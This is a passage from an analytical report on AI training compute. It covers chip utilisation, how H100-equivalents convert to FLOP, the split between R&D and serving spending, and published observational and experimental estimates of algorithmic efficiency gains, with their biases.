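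Training also wears out the electrical equipment around the chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips can start and stop drawing power together within milliseconds. In *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*, Malik cites a former Tesla executive who says that demand can briefly exceed a site's design capacity by 50 percent. One of Malik's sources described cracked gas turbines at Colossus. All the large developers face these strains, so failures probably don't change their shares of usable training compute much, unless a developer is building unusually fast or with unfamiliar equipment.

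### Which peak?

The 35 percent utilisation for Llama is measured against the H100's peak 16-bit speed. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's headline figure doubles this by assuming that half of a model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern that the chip can skip, but large training runs rarely have that pattern. The same Llama training run has a utilisation of about 17 percent when measured against the 1,979 trillion figure and about 9 percent when measured against the headline figure.

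H100e is based on 8-bit speed, so an analyst who converts it to FLOP for 16-bit training by multiplying the count by 1,979 trillion and then by 35 percent gets twice the correct figure. Using 989 trillion with the 35 percent avoids this error. Denain and Wu assume 16-bit training unless the developer states otherwise, and in their sample only MiniMax-M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, was an 8-bit model.

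The mistake cancels out of a share if everyone trains in the same format on similar chips, but not if two totals use different formats. The Chinese government put the country's AI computing power at 2,185 exaFLOP per second (2.185 × 10²¹ operations per second) at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. That equals about 2.2 million H100s if it is a 16-bit figure and 1.1 million if it is an 8-bit one, and ServerNews doesn't specify the format. The choice would nearly double or halve China's share. A smaller problem is that an older chip with no 8-bit mode counts for only half as many H100e as its 16-bit training speed would justify.

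### Other makers' chips and idle capacity in China

Most AI software was written first for Nvidia's chips. On other hardware, engineers often have to write and tune the basic routines themselves, and until they do, the chip falls further short of its peak. Google has avoided this gap with its own TPUs. In 2022 it reported an MFU of 46 percent for PaLM, a language model trained on them, which is higher than Meta achieved on H100s two years later. But Google designs the chip, the network and the software together, so a company that buys an unfamiliar chip from someone else can't expect the same result immediately.

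Huawei's chips appear to do much worse. 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* (2026) reports that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips produce between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as servers with H800s. Cutting Huawei's H100e by that factor would be wrong, because H100e already reflects the chips' lower peak speeds and because the comparison concerns serving models, which depends more on memory than training does. Only the part of the shortfall beyond the difference in peak speed is a loss of utilisation, and the published range doesn't separate the two.

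The same article shows why electrical capacity is a poor guide to each country's share of computing. It cites SemiAnalysis for 24 GW of completed data centres in China, against about 56 GW expected in the United States by the end of 2026. On these figures, China has 43 percent of the American capacity. But the article also cites a Goldman Sachs report that Chinese chips deliver only 10 to 30 percent as much computing per watt as imported ones. If half of China's power fed domestic chips at 20 percent of the imported ones' efficiency, and the rest fed chips as efficient as America's, China's computing would be 26 percent of the American total. Both power figures also include data centres that do no AI work.

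Goldman Sachs found Chinese customers moving into new data centres more slowly than expected, partly because both domestic and imported chips were scarce. In the US, by contrast, some chips are unused because there isn't enough power to run them. An empty building doesn't affect a chip count, but reports of idle Chinese data centres don't always make clear whether there are unused chips inside.

There are signs that some installed chips in China sit idle. ServerNews reports idle data centres under East Data, West Computing, a programme that moves computing from China's crowded eastern provinces to the west, where land and power are cheap. ПРАЙМ's *Китайский рынок вычислительных мощностей сталкивается со структурным дисбалансом* (2026) cites a Shanghai telecoms executive who says surplus and shortage coexist because capacity is often of the wrong chip type, in the wrong place or available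 at the wrong time. A Tencent executive adds that demand is growing three times as fast as supply.

By contrast, Pei Shanpeng, a director at a Chinese power company, says in AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026) that operators run their expensive chips as hard as they can, so they can't easily adjust their power use. The accounts could both be true if the busy chips belong to large technology companies and the idle ones to remote or poorly equipped sites.

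None of the three reports gives a utilisation rate, so any discount for idle chips is a guess. If a quarter of China's chips were idle and none elsewhere were, a Chinese share of 15 percent would fall to 12 percent. The discount suits an estimate for the country, but not one for ByteDance or DeepSeek, because they may be short of chips while a provincial data centre has too many.

### Serving, experiments and final runs

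Even a chip running at full efficiency may not be training a model. Developers use some of their compute to serve users and the rest for research and development (R&D), which includes experiments, generating training data and the final runs that produce released models. The published evidence on this split consists of spending figures from company filings and press reports.

| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D as a share of the two |
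|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai is another Chinese developer. The OpenAI row combines Denain and Wu's R&D estimate with Epoch AI's inference figure, which is based on press reports. Those reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but spread the research cost over several years, which may explain why Denain and Wu's total is higher. Epoch AI compiled the other rows. The Anthropic figures predate its share prospectus, which puts its 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That is 8 percent above the sum in the table.

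The best recent spending breakdown is Anthropic's for the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion of its $8.95 billion total on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access took at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic's own use is inference, so the 66 percent overstates R&D spending in the narrow sense.

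Developers divide their chips between R&D and serving customers differently enough to change their relative shares of R&D compute. Anthropic's total compute at the end of 2025 was 68 percent of OpenAI's, but its R&D compute was 82 percent of OpenAI's if R&D took the same fraction of chips as of spending (about 60 percent at Anthropic and, by Epoch AI's estimate, half at OpenAI). A developer willing to disappoint customers could also move chips from serving to training, and Anthropic describes its compute as one pool shared by all its work. An estimate of what a developer is training should therefore use the actual split, while an estimate of what it could train in an emergency should also count much of its serving capacity.

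Final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of training each released model from its training FLOP, an assumed utilisation and a rental price per chip-hour, then divided the total by the developer's R&D compute spending. Final runs' share was 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could estimate only as between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent.

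These are shares of spending. Final runs take a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently: jobs crash, and chips sit idle between jobs. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for 17.5 percent of the FLOP, compared with 9.6 percent of spending.

A single published training run is therefore a poor guide to the stock of chips behind it. Half of OpenAI's end-2025 stock, running for a year at Llama's 35 percent utilisation, would perform about 10²⁸ FLOP, some 250 times what Llama 3.1 405B took. Lower utilisation in experiments might cut that to 100 times. The fraction of compute that goes into the largest run also changes from year to year. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more training compute for each full generation. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less than GPT-4.5, its predecessor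 of a few months earlier, even though OpenAI's stock of chips quadrupled during 2025.

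## Estimating efficiency rates from published models

GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably took less training compute, so better methods must have made up the difference. Most published estimates of how fast such gains arrive are observational, meaning that researchers infer the rate from models that developers have already released instead of training their own. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of training compute and a measure of capability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare models released years apart.

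### The least compute for a given result

The simpler method tracks the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability over time. A researcher picks the level, such as the score of a well-known model, and lists the later models that reached it. The researcher keeps only the models that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list, then plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. If the line falls by a factor of three each year, the efficiency gain is 3× a year.

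Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their 2024 paper, using two language models from the same year as references. The compute needed to match GPT-2 halved every 5.9 months, an efficiency gain of about 4× a year. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, or about 1.7× a year. They didn't rely on the method because the result depended heavily on the reference model and few later models had known training compute.

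### A scaling law that moves with the calendar

Their main method uses all the models at once. It adds the calendar to the scaling law that links a model's loss L to its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A / (N·e^(pt))^α + B / (D·e^(qt))^β

As before, E is the error that scaling can't remove, and the researchers fit A, B, α and β to the data. The variable t is the number of years since a chosen starting date. The factor e^(pt) turns the actual parameter count into an effective one, which grows at rate p per year even if the model stays the same size. The factor e^(qt) does the same for data. In a year when e^(pt) equals 2, a model with a billion parameters should do as well as a two-billion-parameter model from the starting date, with the data term held equal. Compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at rate p + q, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves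 every ln 2 / (p + q) years.

Ho and colleagues collected the losses of more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard text collections (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). Of these models, 231 had all the data the equation needs. The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, so that no single team dominates. The researchers compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. The variant they chose drops E, which they couldn't estimate reliably from their data, and uses a separate A and B for each text collection.

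The fit gives α = 0.068, β = 0.040, αp = 0.004 and βq = 0.036, so p is about 0.06 and q is 0.90. Their sum is 0.96, and e^0.96 is 2.6, so the compute needed for the same loss fell by a factor of 2.6 each year, halving every 8.7 months. The paper's headline figure, a median over many resamplings of the data, is a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. As an annual rate, that is 2.7×, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×.

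Almost all of this gain appears in the data term, but the split between the two yearly terms is unreliable. Neither differs significantly from zero by itself. When one rises in the resampled data, the other falls, so only their sum is stable. The equation also can't separate cleaner data from algorithms that learn more from the same data.

A smooth yearly rate hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues added a term to their model for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They estimated that switching to it was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That gain equals about two years of progress at the average rate. A developer that adopted the transformer early could have been far ahead of a rival that still used the older design.

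Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of 22,000×. No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×, and Ho and colleagues warn that their work does not prove that very small models can match much larger ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also reports a much smaller total gain, 7.9×, from experiments that retrain old and new designs side by side at a very small scale.

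### One scale for many tests

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of what current models can do, and newer benchmarks wear out quickly as models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by joining 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that each model m has a single capability C_m, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b:

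expected score = σ(a_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a steeper slope, scores rise from near 0 to near 100 percent over a narrower range of capability.

Models can be placed on the same scale without being tested on every benchmark. If some models have scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, those scores show how far apart the two are in difficulty, so models tested on only one of them can also be compared. The researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models, excluding any model with fewer than four. They fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1 because shifting or stretching the whole scale would leave every predicted score unchanged. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best available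 model improved by about 0.55 a year.

To get from capability to efficiency, they write

C = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimate k from families of models that one developer trained with the same recipe at several sizes, so better methods can't pass for extra compute. Three families had enough data, all from Meta: Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

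Twelve models from one company set that slope, and the families disagree. Llama 2 alone implies 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone implies 20×. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried several other methods:

- Estimating k from all models together lowered the rate to 2.7×. This k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so compute gets some of the credit that belongs to the methods.
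- A plain regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20×.
- The least-compute method, applied to narrow bands of capability, gave a median of 10×.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a different measure of capability, the time horizon used by the research organisation METR. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. This figure includes a correction for Llama 3.1, because Meta trained every size on the same amount of text, and adding parameters without adding data wastes some compute.

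Rough numbers illustrate the calculation. METR found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or a 3.3-fold rise each year. With the slope above, compute alone would have had to grow about 14-fold a year to produce that rise. If compute actually grew fourfold a year, better methods account for the remaining factor of 3.5. The full calculation by Whitfill and colleagues also gives 3.5×, with a 95 percent interval of about 2× to 37×. They caution that a slope estimated from two model families may not hold for other models.

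### Catching up and leading

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the least-compute method to models released between 2023 and 2025 and obtained much higher rates. The capability scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose index averaged ten benchmarks, and the compute figures come mostly from Epoch AI. Scher fitted a separate line for every fifth point on the index, and the median rate across these lines is 16× a year. An average weighted toward the lines Scher trusted more is 57×, which the title rounds up. After considering other studies, Scher estimated a rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

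Two Alibaba models give a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, a model from seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, and it uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the older one. Part of the saving in training compute therefore came from using more compute at inference.

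Scher describes these figures as catch-up rates. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that a developer has already achieved. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give a leading developer with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only dates, scores and compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well the old methods would perform with today's compute, and usually nobody has tested this.

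Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the result is possible, may learn how the leader got it, and can train on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Anson Ho, the first-named author of the 2024 paper and of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute but doesn't by itself make a higher level reachable. A catch-up rate is therefore useful for judging how soon a small group could afford to match today's best model. Using it as the leader's multiplier would exaggerate the leader's own progress.

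Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason. Including them lowered the rate only from 6× to 5×. This is weak evidence that distillation matters little, because developers often don't disclose it, so the "undistilled" group may also contain distilled models.

A critic commenting on Scher's post argued that catching up with Llama and Grok should be treated separately from catching up with GPT, Claude and Gemini. In the critic's view, Meta and xAI had used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods, so later developers could easily match their models with less compute. When Scher reran the analysis without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic then withdrew the claim that these two models were responsible for the result. The distinction is still useful for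 comparing developers, because a follower's apparent progress depends partly on how efficient the leader was.

Scher and the critic disagreed more about the method than about their forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored just above 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some developer would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the benchmarks in its index, so a fair check has to use the 2025 version.

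### How the rates compare

| Source | Method | Compute saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with a calendar term | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Least compute | – | 1.7–4.1× across three reference models |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Slope from Llama families | 6× | 1–50× across families |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Slope from all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95% interval) |
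| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Least compute | 10× (median) | 2–400× across capability bands |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2–37× (95% interval) |
| Scher, 2025 | Least compute | 16× (median), 57× (weighted) | 2–30,000× across index levels |
| Scher, 2025 | Judgement | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |
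| Epoch AI's newsletter, 2026 | Ho's judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |

Epoch AI's newsletter rounds the 2024 estimate to 3× and, after a recalculation with newer data, gives it a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64×. Whitfill also found a bug in that paper's code, but fixing it changed the numbers only slightly.

The chosen level of capability accounts for much of the spread. In Scher's data, the compute needed for an index score of 45 fell 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed for 50 fell only twofold. Progress can't differ that much between neighbouring levels. Scher gave the trend for 50 no weight in the average because it is based on two models.

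With so few record-holders, one unusual pair of models can determine the whole slope. The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less estimated compute. GPT-5 gives an even stranger result. OpenAI released it about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month for a year would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million×.

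Software almost certainly does not improve at that rate, so OpenAI's methods were probably already better than xAI's when xAI trained Grok 4. If the compute estimates are right, this pair suggests a fivefold difference in efficiency between two developers at nearly the same date. Such differences are noise when estimating a common annual rate, but a study of concentration needs to measure them.

Errors in the compute estimates also tend to make the least-compute method overstate efficiency gains. The method picks the models with the lowest estimates, and those estimates are often too low. As researchers add more models, the lowest estimate can keep falling even if efficiency doesn't improve. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of 200× a year, largely because of wrong figures for a few models, including one from the Qwen family. Missing estimates can also overstate the rate. OpenAI's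 o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but without a good estimate for o1, the trend line starts at Grok 3. If o1 did use less, the line starts too high and falls too steeply.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would make recent models look more efficient than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks for which leading labs had published scores with those for which they hadn't. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, but random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time, so they found no clear sign of tuning. With k at 0.168, a gap of 0.12 corresponds to a factor of two in compute, though tuning would raise the estimated annual rate only if it had become heavier over time.

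The Artificial Analysis index has a related bias toward recent models. It includes many tasks that require models to use software tools, and hardly anyone trained models for such tasks in 2023. Scher defends the choice by arguing that people now care about these tasks. The index is therefore reasonable for estimating how cheaply a developer could match a current model, but less suitable for measuring how much training methods have improved since 2023.

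### The assumption of equal software

Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the calendar equation's assumption of equal software can distort the estimated rate in either direction. Selection bias arises because developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their methods are.

For example, on an invented test, ten times the effective compute adds ten points. One developer always has ten times as much compute as the other. From one year to the next, both increase their compute tenfold and improve their methods fourfold. Each developer's score therefore rises by 16 points, 10 from compute and 6 from better methods.

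An analyst who sees only the scores, compute and dates must work out how much compute contributed. If the analyst assumes equal software, the gap between the two developers in a single year seems to give the answer:

| | Equally efficient | Large developer twice as efficient | Small developer twice as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the developers in one year | 10 points | 13 points | 7 points |
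| Rise in each developer's score over the year | 16 points | 16 points | 16 points |
| Left for software after subtracting the gap | 6 points | 3 points | 9 points |
| Estimated efficiency gain (true gain 4×) | 4× | 1.7× | about 20× |
| Large developer's true share of effective compute | 91% | 95% | 83% |

When the large developer is more efficient, the analyst concludes that ten times the compute is worth 13 points. That leaves only 3 points for software, which corresponds to a 1.7× gain (10^(3/13)). When the small developer is more efficient, the analyst underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates the effect of software. The equation fits the scores perfectly in all three cases, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that the assumption is wrong. The analyst would also put the large developer's share of effective compute at 91 percent in every case.

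Whitfill argues that the published rates could be biased in either direction. They would be too low if the firms with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, but too high if developers with much better methods scale up less because they can stay ahead without it. Whitfill ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, setting the true growth in data efficiency at 45 percent a year. The estimated growth was 16.5 percent when the correlation between dataset size and software quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

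One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 paper's β is 0.04. The rate q is the yearly data term divided by β, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 makes q about nine times smaller. Because q is an exponent, this reduces a 2.5× yearly improvement in the use of data to about 1.1×.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noted that about 80 percent of their models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, and that rival scaling laws with very different exponents predict similar losses over much of that range. The factor of nine is therefore better read as a possible size for the error than as a correction to apply.

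*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k within one developer's family of models, which avoids confusing that developer's extra compute with another developer's better methods. But the trend in b still follows whichever models lead at each date. If an efficient developer overtakes an inefficient one, b jumps even though neither has improved its methods. Whitfill prefers experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves.

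### The case for "several times a year"

Ho concedes most of this. Epoch AI's newsletter calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. But for three main reasons, Ho still thinks software efficiency probably improves severalfold each year.

Different methods all produce high rates, and Ho doubts that this is a coincidence. The agreement is some evidence that the rates are high, but the studies are not independent. They take much of their compute data from Epoch AI, and nearly all the studies in the table infer progress from models that developers chose to build, so a bias from those choices could affect all of them.

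Ho also cites figures from AI companies. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, next to the 2024 paper's eight-month halving time and a third estimate of 3× a year. The three numbers are close, but they measure different things. The 2024 paper covers the main training of models up to 2023, Amodei's figure has no published method, and the third estimate comes from the falling price of running models.

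OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about the same training compute as its GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho infers an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year from how MMLU scores rose with compute in other GPT models. Differences between companies can't explain the result, since OpenAI developed both models. But distillation might explain it, because OpenAI had much stronger models by 2025 and could have trained gpt-oss-20b on their outputs.

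Ho's best guess of 10× is higher than this because it also covers training after the main run, which most of the studies capture only in part. Ho doesn't hold this estimate firmly.

If all developers improve efficiency at the same rate, that rate does not change their shares of effective compute over time, but it determines how much a software lag reduces a developer's share. Suppose two developers have equal hardware, but one uses methods six months behind the other's. If efficiency grows 10× a year, the follower is 32 percent as efficient as the leader, and the leader has 76 percent of their combined effective compute. At the ends of Ho's interval, 2× and 50× a year, the leader's share is 59 percent and 88 percent.

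## Measuring efficiency gains by experiment and across scales

Researchers can avoid the bias from developers' choices by training the models themselves. But few can afford a large training run, let alone two that differ in a single component, so most train tiny models and then have to judge whether the result would hold for large ones.

### Removing one innovation at a time

The basic experiment is an ablation. A researcher trains a modern model, trains it again with one component swapped for its older equivalent, and compares how much compute the two versions need to reach the same loss. If the older version needs 1.5 times as much compute, the modern component's efficiency gain is 1.5×.

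*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a group based mostly at MIT, reports ablations of this kind on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The researchers trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter and tuned its learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. None of the gains was large:

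- 1.87× from rescaling the numbers inside the model before each layer instead of after it
- 1.67× from AdamW, the usual optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), over the older SGD
- 1.44× from rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text
- 1.17× from a newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer
- less than 1.05× from newer schedules for changing the learning rate during training

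In two tests, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is what researchers usually assume it will be. The first test used a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, built by reversing four changes at once. The modern Transformer was 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro version, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. The second test compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and is the kind of network that Transformers replaced. The measured gain was 7.9 times, while multiplication predicts 21.7 times.

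Their explanation is that components of the same age suit each other. An old engine in a new car may perform worse than it did in the old car, so swapping one part exaggerates what that part contributed. This is plausible, but the two comparisons amount to one piece of evidence, because the prediction of 21.7× includes the same four changes and both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7. The size of the shortfall also depends on how they estimate the gain. They took 1.33× from curves fitted to models of several sizes, but according to a footnote, individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×.

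Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found almost no shortfall when they trained small GPT-2-style models with three improvements, separately and together. In a model with about 50 million parameters, the separate gains multiply to 3.65×, and the measured combined gain was 3.48×. With about 110 million parameters, the figures were 1.92× and 1.80×. Multiplying published gains will probably overstate a developer's efficiency multiplier, but the error was 5 to 7 percent in this study and nearly threefold in the other.

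### Gains that grow with the training run

A gain of 7.9× is far smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues' observational method implies for 2012 to 2023. The difference could be explained if new methods help more as compute increases, because developers used far more compute in 2023 than in 2012. A scaling experiment tests for this by training each design at several sizes and comparing the slopes of the resulting curves.

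For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs in the lower part of that range, on eight of Nvidia's older V100 chips. They fitted each design's results to

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−γ)

where L is the loss, C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent γ came out at 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Loss therefore falls faster for the Transformer as compute grows, and an LSTM needs an ever larger multiple of the Transformer's compute to keep up. The Retro and modern Transformers had nearly the same slope, so the four later changes gave roughly the same gain at every size tested.

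They found one other gain that depends strongly on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Kaplan recommended that developers with more compute enlarge the model faster than the dataset. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that the two should grow in equal proportion. A developer that follows the first rule ends up with too little data for its model, and the imbalance gets worse at larger compute budgets. The gain from switching to the second rule was calculated rather than measured in training runs, and the calculation assumes that the Chinchilla law is correct.

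Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the level they take as the compute frontier of 2023, gives these gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Part of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size against data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | about 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

Measured in logarithms, which suit gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total. The total works out to about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 2.83× that the paper derives from Ho and colleagues' halving time, rounded to eight months. These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version gave a total of 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, and some commentary still uses those numbers.

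Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses that first version to show how much of the measured progress depended on bigger training runs. The efficiency gain over an LSTM reaches 21,400× by 2025 with compute rising as it did, but would have been 155× if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that slower progress would have come from the switch to Transformers.

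### How far the extrapolation can go

Epoch AI's newsletter, discussing the first version, calls the extrapolation heroic. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so projecting them to the 2023 frontier means extending the line about 100,000-fold. The fit used only runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the LSTM's slope comes from roughly a tenfold range of compute, and a small change in that slope greatly changes the projection. The paper's sensitivity checks put the total gain between 485× and 35,860×, and its widest range is 17× to 2.16 million×.

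Translation models offer a rough outside check. Sanderson and colleagues used compute figures from the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. A small Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as an older system that needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of 23×. A larger one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP performed about as well as a system that needed 1.2 × 10²¹, a gain of 52×. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolated a gain of about 91× for 2017. The translation gains are lower, but within about a factor of four, and they also rise with scale. However, they come from a different task, and the second comparison is with an ensemble of several models, which takes a lot of compute to reach a given score.

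The measured gain also depends on which LSTM is used as the baseline. The researchers used a one-layer design from before 2018 to measure historical progress. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern descendant of the LSTM reaches a lower loss than a Transformer at the same training compute. Measured against that design, the gain from using a Transformer would be less than 1×, so a gain reported relative to an LSTM needs to include the date of the LSTM design.

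Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether architecture changes the slope. The paper cites a 2017 study that found the same data-scaling exponent for LSTMs and another recurrent design, and a 2022 study that found little difference between translation models with and without LSTM components. But a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers.

### Gains that shrink, and the effect of tuning

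Some methods help small models more than large ones. Sanderson and colleagues call an improvement compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot at high compute but helps little or even hurts performance at low compute. They class rotary encoding and layer normalisation as compute-independent. Their compute-dependent improvements include the Transformer and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

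Their experiments only partly support this division. The three improvements they classed as compute-independent gave a combined gain of 3.5× in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger one, so even these gains depended on size. Sparse attention wasted compute in the smaller model, with a gain of 0.52×, and had a gain of 0.96× in the larger one. The 0.96× figure conflicts with their reported losses. The larger model reached a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 unmodified, and by their formula a lower loss should mean a gain above 1×. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to helpful as the model roughly doubled in size, which would fit their theory better than the 0.96× figure does. They also stopped every run after 50,000 steps, while a full-size model of this type needs about 600,000.

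Research on optimisers shows that tuning can easily create or hide a dependence on scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as efficient on the largest. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only with the right rule for adjusting the training settings as the model grows. With a weaker rule, Muon's gain fell below 1.1 times on the largest model.

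In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a later variant of Muon was 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, where ordinary Muon was about 10 percent faster, and the variant's lead grew during training. But an advantage in the main training run may not last through further training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that AdamW models overtake Muon models after further training on a narrower dataset, if the main run used enough data. Larger models needed less data per parameter in the main run for this to happen.

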